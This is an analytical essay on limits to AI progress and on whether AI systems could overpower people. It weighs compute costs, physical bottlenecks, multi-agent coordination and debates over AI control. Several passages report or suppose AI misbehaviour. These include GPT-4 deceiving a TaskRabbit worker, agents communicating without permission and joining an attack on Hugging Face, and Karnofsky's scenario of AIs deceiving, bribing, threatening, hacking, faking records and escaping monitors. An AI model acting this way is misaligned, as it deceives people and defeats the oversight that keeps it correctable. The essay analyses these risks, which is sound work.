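Reasoning models are part of the explanation. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores to calculate AI prices adjusted for quality. These prices have fallen faster than standard methods suggest, but what buyers actually pay has stagnated because reasoning models use more tokens. For example, if the price of a million tokens falls from $10 to $2 while an answer grows from 1,000 tokens to 5,000, the buyer gets a better answer but still pays one cent for it.

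Newer models don't always need more tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Its price per token was only 20% lower, so most of the saving presumably came from using fewer tokens. By OpenAI's own figures, both quality and cost improved within three months.

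The evidence supports Dettmers's premise about the cost of building models that are better than today's best. The price of existing abilities is falling through a separate process. Even if no better model ever appeared, current ones could become much cheaper to run, and a company with a fixed budget could then run many more copies.

### From a slowdown to a ceiling

We can roughly estimate how much progress would slow if budgets stopped growing. Suppose that more computation was the only cause of the index's rise, so that every fivefold increase brought 14 points. If spending stayed flat and performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the index would rise by

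14 × ln(1.49) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 3.5 points a year

That is a quarter of the present rate. By Epoch's old rule of thumb, the time horizon would then double about every 17 months instead of every four or five. Better software would shorten the doubling time. If chips also stopped improving, as Dettmers expects, it would be the only source of progress left.

Dettmers's argument makes a slowdown of this kind plausible. To establish that AI systems can't surpass humans, he would also have to show that the money or the chips run out before these systems reach human performance, because nothing in his argument connects the cost of computation with human ability. Diminishing returns make each improvement cost more than the last, both below the human level and above it.

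Limits on chips, power or money can no longer stop AI systems from surpassing humans at chess, typed persuasion and some open problems in mathematics, because they already have. Solving problems that had defeated mathematicians looks like extending the frontier of capability, although Dettmers describes superintelligence as only filling gaps behind it. Systems also do large projects faster than any person could. According to Anthropic, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies for eight days and produced one that starts up on a laptop, with its own windows, file storage and network drivers.

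In much ordinary work, however, people are still ahead. In November 2026, Epoch gave real tasks from its own office to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index, but none met the standard it expects of an employee. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the best system succeeded on 16.1% of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. The best score had been 2.5% the previous October. If progress had stopped that July, most freelancers in these fields would have kept their advantage.

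Dettmers's conclusion that AGI will never happen also depends on his definition of AGI. His definition includes physical work, so AI systems could surpass people at every task done on a computer and still not meet it.

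## How far does the need to act in the physical world hold AI systems back?

An AI system that surpassed people at every task done on a computer would still have no hands. It could get physical work done only through people or machines that respond to its messages, which would limit what it could achieve, and having to wait for them would limit how soon it could achieve it.

### Acting without a body

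An AI system can do a lot through software alone. It can write programs, place orders and move money, and agents have broken into outside organisations' computers during tests. Many powerful people work in a similar way. A chief executive rarely operates the company's machines and instead directs the factory through meetings and emails. An AI system can also give instructions by email.

An AI system that relies on people to carry out its instructions can most simply get their help by paying them. In a 2023 test by outside testers, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve one of the picture puzzles websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. A researcher operated the site for the model, but AI agents can now operate many websites themselves. In early 2026, a site called RentAHuman opened to let them book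 people for errands.

An AI system without money might persuade people to do physical work for it, since AI systems have already out-argued champion debaters and raised more for charity than professional canvassers. But months of skilled work require lasting cooperation, unlike a quick decision to give away part of a pound. The people who agree to help may also not know how to do the job.

### Can advice replace practised hands?

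*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped biology laboratory. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use. Half could search the internet but not use language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

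Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is not evidence that the models had an effect, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real one. The result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

The models seemed to help with some of the work. In the cell-culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the people with models succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55% succeeded. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with models reached the step. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74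 to 2.6.

Language models already did better than experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so a lack of knowledge probably wasn't the main obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows what to do with your hands. Bad advice was also an obstacle. In the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and chemicals. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but they won't improve the user's manual skills.

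An AI system with a budget could also hire an experienced technician instead of a beginner. This trial is therefore better evidence about amateurs who consult a model than about a model that can hire professionals.

### Laboratories and robots that take instructions

In some laboratories, a computer can run experiments by sending instructions to robots. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment in a system called Coscientist. It planned and ran two well-known chemical reactions without human decisions, although a person had to move the plates between instruments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions, Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, and the cost of producing a test protein fell by 40%. These laboratories suit experiments that consist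 of repeatedly moving small amounts of liquid. Testing a jet engine or treating a sick animal requires other equipment and usually people.

Dettmers expects robots to have a limited impact. He says their learning follows scaling laws much like those of language models, so they need enormous amounts of data. The text for language models was already on the internet, but someone has to collect physical data by moving real objects, and he thinks this costs too much in a world with so much detail. He adds that factories already have specialised machines, which are faster and more precise than a general-purpose robot would be, and that China has "dark factories" that run without workers. He thinks most of the remaining jobs, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts or unloading a dishwasher, aren't worth automating.

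The cost of the data may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. GPT-3's training text would take one person about 3,800 years to say aloud, or 33 million hours. Paying people $30 an hour to steer robots for that long would cost

33 million × $30 ≈ $1 billion

plus the robots. This is less than 3% of the cost of the New Carlisle data centre. The comparison is crude, because nobody knows how much a model learns from an hour of robot work compared with an hour of speech, and newer language models have used far more text than GPT-3.

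Simulation can also supply some of the experience. In 2019 OpenAI gave a robot hand the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice at turning the faces of a Rubik's cube. The real hand could then solve a cube, but it succeeded only about 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles.

Dettmers's claim that the remaining physical jobs aren't worth much is hard to reconcile with his description of physical work as the largest sector of the economy. Nurses, builders and plumbers work in places that weren't set up for machines. Machines can sometimes cope with such places. Driverless taxis, for example, carry paying passengers in several American cities, although this took their developers well over a decade. For now, AI systems still depend on people for jobs such as mending a burst pipe.

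### When thinking is no longer the slow part

Suppose a research project takes ten months, of which eight go on thinking and two on waiting for experiments. If an AI system does the thinking 100 times faster, that part takes two and a half days, but the experiments still take two months. Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a computation, applies here too:

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8

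The project runs 4.8 times faster, and even instant thinking couldn't make it more than five times faster. At this point, speeding up the experiments would help much more. Doing them in half the time would raise the overall speedup from 4.8 to 9.3.

Human researchers have to wait for the same experiments, so the wait limits how far ahead AI systems can get but doesn't keep them at the human level. A laboratory that finished five years' work every year would still get far ahead of its competitors.

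In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei asks what would be in short supply if intelligence were abundant. He runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has an interest in the answer. He lists five limits on what greater intelligence can achieve. First, the outside world has its own pace, and cells and animals grow no faster when the scientist studying them is cleverer. Second, data may be missing, as in particle physics, where new evidence requires ever larger accelerators. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Fourth, people impose constraints through laws, habits and fears, which is one reason supersonic passenger flight never became common. Fifth, nobody can break the laws of physics.

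Amodei expects AI to eventually find ways around most of these limits, though not around the laws of physics. For example, biologists might learn to do in a dish what now requires a live animal. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speedup. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if the steps that can't go faster take up at most a tenth of the time today. Clinical trials of a new drug usually take years, so his forecast depends on shortening them or running many more at once.

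### More code but few more releases

Software developers have used AI long enough for us to measure how much of the extra speed carries through to the end of a project. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

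| Stage of the work | Output with all three tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages, where people still review the code and launch the product. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the figure for commits includes agents that work alone and the figure for releases doesn't. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software. With the other two tools alone, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases. Each release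 may also contain more than it used to, which a simple count would miss.

The extra software has not gained many more users either. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) looked at the 1,500 most downloaded packages for the programming language Python. The typical package had five or six releases a year between 2018 and 2025, with no sustained rise.

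Nothing physical slows these developers down. Reviewing code is mental work, and an AI system may eventually do that too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that gets more research out of the same chips from progress that shrinks the share of tasks only people can do. Under Amdahl's law, if the human share of a project falls from 20% to 5%, the greatest possible speedup rises from 5 times to 20 times, whereas running more copies of the same system leaves it at 5 times. Finding users may be harder to automate, because apps compete for limited human attention.

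### How well can thought replace experiments?

Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a project as fixed, but a researcher can often run fewer experiments by thinking harder, or think less by running more experiments. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. For example, if wages rise by 10% relative to the price of machines and companies respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5.

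A standard formula for output from experiments K and thinking L, with equal shares, is

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

output = 1 ÷ (½/K + ½/L)

If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, output rises from 1 to 2 and no further. This is the same as Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking. The ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity gets close to 1:

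| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speedup from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software, but the table doesn't apply directly to their model, which has several stages.

AI research may have a high elasticity because its experiments are computations, which don't involve waiting for cells to grow. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. As computation became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which would mean that thought can easily replace computation.

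Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computation in their model with the number of experiments nearly as large as the leading AI models, because smaller experiments may not be informative. The leading AI models kept growing, so each of these experiments became more expensive even as computation became cheaper. This change in measure moved the estimated elasticity to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

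The same observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also weak, and Whitfill and Wu themselves recommend caution. They had to assume that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training, and they pieced together many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

Economists have estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for American manufacturing. At that elasticity, unlimited AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), doubts such low estimates and finds a sixfold ceiling implausible, because brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. He adds that the estimates typically come from data in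 which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of two, while AI could increase the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

Davidson also disputes the claim that only near-frontier experiments count. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past decade, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. That would be surprising if the elasticity were zero. His preferred range for the elasticity, 0.83 to 1, rests largely on his own judgement and conversations with researchers, and he calls the work a rough research note. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion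 be?* estimates that, without additional chips, AI progress over a year could easily be three times faster than it has been and might be more than ten times faster. It rules out thirty times faster unless researchers find a fundamentally new approach.

Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. The new paper asks when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. In its model, this happens if

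return to research × research gain per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, because making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

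Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, after a period in which its score rose by about 16 points. That works out at 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain. They also expect the rate to rise. Because 9% is an average, the latest rate could already be higher. If the first doubling of productivity took 12 points and the second took 4, the latest rate would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

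Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee lasting acceleration. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress then depends on something else. People can also intervene. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also think acceleration is more likely in areas such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check results quickly, than in work that has to deal with messy real-world conditions.

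### Could a better reasoner manage with fewer experiments?

Yudkowsky argued in the story *That Alien Message* (2008) that people use evidence very inefficiently. In his view, even Einstein wasted most of the evidence he had, though he used it better than other physicists did. Yudkowsky thinks a large team of experts who studied every bit of a message from another world could work out basic laws of motion from one or two frames of video. His boldest claim is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible hypothesis by the third frame.

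A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that the claim is wrong, or at least misleading, mainly because many theories fit a small amount of data. At 30 frames a second, an apple released in the first frame has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second and 22 by the third. Constant acceleration fits those positions exactly, but it can fit any three positions, so the match confirms nothing. Relativity changes the fall by roughly one part in a billion, which over 22 millimetres is less than the width of an atom and too small for any webcam to record. A superintelligence would have to choose between the theories on other grounds, and if it preferred the simplest one, it would probably choose Newton's.

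The objection doesn't refute all of Yudkowsky's claim, because he said that relativity might not be the favourite hypothesis. A very good reasoner may think of the right theory early, but to rely on it, the reasoner needs evidence against the alternatives, and that can mean waiting for someone to build a better instrument.

A better reasoner can still save a great deal of time in ordinary research. Suppose a company knows that one of 64 additives is ruining its concrete, which engineers normally test after it has hardened for 28 days. Testing one additive at a time would take 32 tests on average, or nearly two and a half years. Instead, the company could number the additives from 0 to 63, write each number as six binary digits, and pour six batches on the same day. The first batch contains every additive whose first digit is 1, the second every additive whose second digit is 1, and so on.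 The six results give the digits of the harmful additive's number, 1 for a bad batch and 0 for a good one, so the company can identify it in 28 days.

It takes at least six yes-or-no results to guarantee finding the right one of 64 possibilities, so no intelligence could manage with five unless it already had reason to suspect some additives more than others. It also couldn't make the concrete set faster by thinking, but it might get an answer sooner by predicting the final strength from early measurements, as engineers already do with seven-day tests. A better reasoner therefore shortens the part of the project that seemed fixed under Amdahl's law, though usually not to zero.

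Simulation can replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein in minutes or hours, while laboratory methods can take months or years. DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment over five decades. For many questions, such as how a new drug will affect a whole human body, no comparable collection of results exists, and nobody knows the biology well enough to simulate it from first principles.

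Existing research may contain discoveries that no one has noticed. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder points out in Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) that no human can read the whole scientific literature, but an AI system could. It might notice that a drug that failed against one disease should work against another, or that a mathematician in one field has already solved a problem troubling researchers in another. Someone would still have to test the drug, but the mathematical solution would not require laboratory work.

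### Who builds the robots?

Hossenfelder agrees that AI will soon outsmart people but doubts that it will quickly transform the economy. She was responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted computing clusters that use 100 gigawatts by 2030 and robot factories that build more robot factories. She argues that before robots can mine and transport the materials for all this, someone has to build those robots, from materials that also need mining. A manufacturer can't greatly increase the output of one advanced product unless the suppliers of every component do the same. Officials have to approve plans, and everything that people must do is slow. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just planning its next collider. Hossenfelder expects the robot revolution to take decades at best.

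Dettmers similarly argues that even a superintelligence wouldn't speed up the development of computer memory, because engineers have to manufacture each new design, test it and fit it together with the other parts. This is probably too strong, since better designs could mean fewer rounds of testing, but each round would still take time in a factory.

How long it would take to build a robot workforce depends mainly on how fast production can double. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number would double every eight years and reach a billion, or one robot for every eight people alive today, in about 60 years. If it doubled every year, it would reach a billion in about eight years.

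Yearly doubling has a wartime precedent. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. It did this partly by converting existing car factories and hiring millions of available workers. A robot industry would have to keep doubling for twice as long. So Hossenfelder's "decades" may be too cautious if governments and companies make robots an overwhelming priority, though an expansion within a year or two looks unachievable. AI systems would also have to start the expansion with mines, ports and factories that people own and run.

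## How large an advantage would AI systems need to overpower people?

Even if no AI system could ever plan a military campaign better than the best human generals, an army in which every officer was that good would be hard to beat. But AI systems that far surpassed people at everything done on a computer might well lose a conflict if people could cut off their electricity at any time.

Knowing that AI systems have limits therefore doesn't tell us whether they could overpower people. Limits would rule this out only if they kept AI systems from gaining a large enough advantage to win against people who resist. The capability needed for that advantage could be no higher than the human level, or it could be far above it.

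### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes in 2022 that AI systems wouldn't have to be far cleverer than people to overpower them. He considers only whether AI systems could do this if they worked together, not whether they would want to. He imagines AI systems that have no bodies and are no smarter than a person, but can do anything that a person working remotely from a computer can do.

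Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky assumed that the first such system would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 FLOP to train, and need 10^14 FLOP a second to run. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money and rent more chips to run more copies.

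Karnofsky concedes that people's ability to switch off computers would make things harder for AI systems, but he expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting servers and buying property for them. They might also break into a company's computers and fake the records so that they appeared to be doing their normal work. Running only a few copies wouldn't remove the danger, because one that escaped could rent computing power and make more copies of itself.

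Karnofsky answers the objection that AI systems have no bodies by arguing that they could recruit human allies and operate robots and military equipment remotely. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such a population, and therefore about AI systems too.

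The comparison leaves out an important weakness. People on another planet would have their own power stations, whereas AI systems depend on ours. Someone has to mend the power lines and replace the broken chips, and a large robot workforce would take years to build. If AI systems turned on everyone before that workforce existed, they would probably lose their electricity, so they would need many people to keep working for them, willingly or not.

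### How many copies could run at once?

Karnofsky's training run is very large. Suppose instead that a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Its hardware must then be doing

5 × 10^26 ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP a second

The model with 100 billion weights in the earlier example needed 10^13 FLOP a second for a single conversation. If each copy needs that much, the same hardware could run about 5.8 million copies at once.

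These inputs are assumptions, and changing them moves the answer a long way:

| Assumption | Copies running at once |
|---|---|
| 100 billion weights per token, chips as busy as in training | 5.8 million |
| 10 billion weights per token | 58 million |
| 1 trillion weights per token | 580,000 |
| Chips half as busy as in training | 2.9 million |
| Chips a fortieth as busy as in training | 145,000 |
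| 10^15 FLOP a second per copy, Carlsmith's middle figure for a brain | 58,000 |

The rows about busy chips matter because running a model usually uses less of a chip's capacity than training does. By Fu's figures, a realistic estimate would halve the number of copies, and chips that each serve only one conversation could be a fortieth as busy.

A developer may also own many more chips than it uses for one training run. If the Colossus 2 data centre used all its power for chips like those of early 2025 and ran them at 10% of capacity, it could run 95 million of the 10^13-FLOP copies.

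A copy of an AI system can work 168 hours a week, so 5.8 million copies could put in as many hours as 24 million people with 40-hour jobs. But Karnofsky's argument requires each copy to be as good as a skilled person, and today's models still fail at much ordinary office work, which running more copies would not fix.

### Do copies make a good team?

People in an organisation can correct each other partly because they make different mistakes. Copies of a model often make the same ones. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a group of N similar ones is worth:

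effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is 0 if the opinions are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If ρ is 0.5, 30 copies are worth 1.9 independent opinions, and a million copies are worth only 2.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studied groups of up to 30 AI agents, mostly copies of small open models. The title refers to a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone. After the agents debated hard multiple-choice questions, the answers from 30 copies were no more varied than those from one. The copies often improved their answers in a second round, but they improved almost as much when they saw only their own earlier answers as when they saw each other's.

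Mixing different agents helps. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two different agents could do as well as 16 identical ones, again with small open models. But models from different companies share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of tests and 60% in another. These rates were at least about double those expected by chance, and more accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often.

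A majority vote among AI models can be much less accurate when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority answer was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

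In all these experiments, several agents answer the same question. Dividing up a job is different, because a thousand copies can translate a thousand documents even if they all misunderstand the same words. How much this helps depends on whether the parts of the job can be done independently. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of agents to single agents across 260 configurations. The teams' results ranged from 81% better than a single agent's on financial analysis, which is easy to split up, to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step constrained the next. Errors also spread much more in teams whose members worked separately than in teams with a coordinator that checked the results.

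Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computation as the single agent, so each member had less. That is a fair test for a company with a fixed budget, but Karnofsky's copies would each have a full share of hardware. The copies' harder problem would be sharing what they know. *Silo-Bench* (2026) splits the information for a task among several agents, who must communicate to solve it. Teams of two performed 15 to 49% worse than a single agent that had all the information, and teams of 50 performed 80 to 100% worse on the harder tasks.

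Some models cope with groups much better than others. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes group tasks that succeed only if every agent's final action is correct. With one model, Sol, each agent was right 96% of the time, so ten agents should all be right about

0.96^10 ≈ 66%

of the time, and the actual figure was 69%. With another, Muse, groups of four or more never succeeded, partly because individual agents got worse as the group grew.

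In practice, large teams of AI agents have done best on work that software can easily divide and check. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the 100,000-line compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini works for Anthropic, which sells the model. But Anthropic also observed in August 2026 that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a result, and struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers.

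Developers are trying to fix this. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that models will learn to coordinate copies during training, instead of relying on roles that programmers assign. It cites a team of agents that did 90% better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research test. The poor results for teams are therefore weak evidence that copies will always work together badly.

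Karnofsky's scenario also requires copies to cooperate when nobody has asked them to. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without permission in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face and reached some milestones that they probably couldn't have reached alone. The investigators add that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped or distracted the agents. Still, copies evidently don't need a human organiser to start a large joint project.

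Keeping such a project hidden gets harder as it grows. Suppose that 5.8 million copies were plotting together, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plot away. If those chances were independent, the probability that none of them did so would be

(1 − 0.000001)^5,800,000 ≈ 0.3%

Copies of one model don't behave independently, so they might instead all keep the secret. People would also have to act on what they found. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he points out that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people can still start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to coordinate.

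### Did the conquistadors win with a small advantage?

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that to overpower people, AI systems might need to be much better than them in only one or two respects. They say that groups of people have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others, and that small advantages can compound very quickly. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered.

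Compounding can certainly turn a small lead into a large one. If one side's resources grow by 20% a year and the other's by 10%, a pair that started equal will differ by a factor of

(1.20 ÷ 1.10)^30 ≈ 14

after 30 years. This assumes that the slower side never copies what the faster side is doing, and that neither side interferes with the other's growth.

Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) lists disease and divisions among the native peoples, along with steel weapons, as the main causes of Spanish success. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, who had steel swords, guns and horses. In June 1520, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed several hundred of them. Smallpox from Europe then swept through the city and killed the new emperor. When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan the next year, he had fewer than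 1,000 Spaniards but tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs.

So the example doesn't show that a small advantage in technology or planning is enough. The Spaniards had that advantage in 1520 and lost. They also never conquered the Mapuche of southern Chile, who soon learned to fight on horseback and held them off for more than two centuries.

The role of local allies, however, makes Karnofsky's argument more plausible. Cortés didn't have to be stronger than all the peoples of Mexico, because he could help some of them defeat others. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join him and couldn't foresee what Spanish rule would bring. AI systems might find allies in the same way, by offering money, weapons or technology to one side in a human conflict. So an estimate of the advantage AI systems would need should not assume that everyone would resist them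 together.

### What if people have AI systems too?

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect people to respond as the Mapuche did, by adopting the other side's tools. They think power comes from technology, knowledge and institutions rather than from brains, so people who use AI gain power as AI improves. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they describe the feared disaster as a chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more and more power, until people lose control. They want to stop capable systems from gaining that power. Many people who worry about superintelligence think very capable systems would inevitably gain it, so they concentrate on giving those systems safe goals, which researchers call alignment.

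One way to do this is to follow the rule of least privilege from computer security, which gives each user only the access that a task requires. An AI system that answers questions about gas bills, for example, can be allowed to read customers' accounts but not move their money. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest monitoring, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes, and making actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every step, because the person would soon start approving steps without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

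They expect companies to do much of this in their own interest, since poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors. They note that among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had worse reputations and failed. But a crash embarrasses a driverless car's maker immediately, whereas an AI system that behaved well until it had a chance to seize power would give its owner no warning.

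Their optimism also depends on AI systems not becoming much more capable than people who use AI. They say control would be even easier if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded, but those fears look more credible now that AI systems have out-argued champion debaters.

Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project object to comparing AI systems with people who have AI. They cite a half-serious paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human, since a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. But that person doesn't control the train, and people in a conflict with AI systems might not control their own AI systems either.

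Karnofsky considers the objection that different companies and governments will have their own AI systems, which will keep each other in check. He replies that this wouldn't help if the systems cooperated with each other instead of with their owners. The systems might also make the same mistakes. If an AI monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, adding a second monitor with independent weaknesses would reduce this to 1%, but adding a copy of the same model might not reduce it at all. There is evidence that even different companies' models make similar errors, which suggests that two of them together would often miss between 1% and 10%. A simple program that blocks all large payments has different weaknesses from a language model, so it may add more protection than a second language model would.

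Alexander and his co-authors agree that control is useful, but mainly early on, while AI systems are near the human level. They think it could work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and passive, which they don't expect. They compare ordinary computer security with espionage. A company defending itself against petty criminals can assume the attacker has limited resources and its own spam filter isn't working against it. An intelligence agency can assume neither, so it carefully checks whether its employees are loyal. On this view, even if people restricted what a superintelligence could reach, they would still need to make sure it wasn't hostile.

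The threshold therefore depends partly on what people choose to do. AI systems would need a much smaller advantage if people had already connected them to bank accounts, power grids and factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be slow and cautious about giving AI systems such access, and point out that hospitals and courts still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to predict what individuals will do. Alexander and his co-authors reply that the most aggressive users will set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without a decision by their hospitals.

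Armed forces are the hardest case for a policy of withholding access, because they may want AI systems to help operate weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. Alexander and his co-authors write that by the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.
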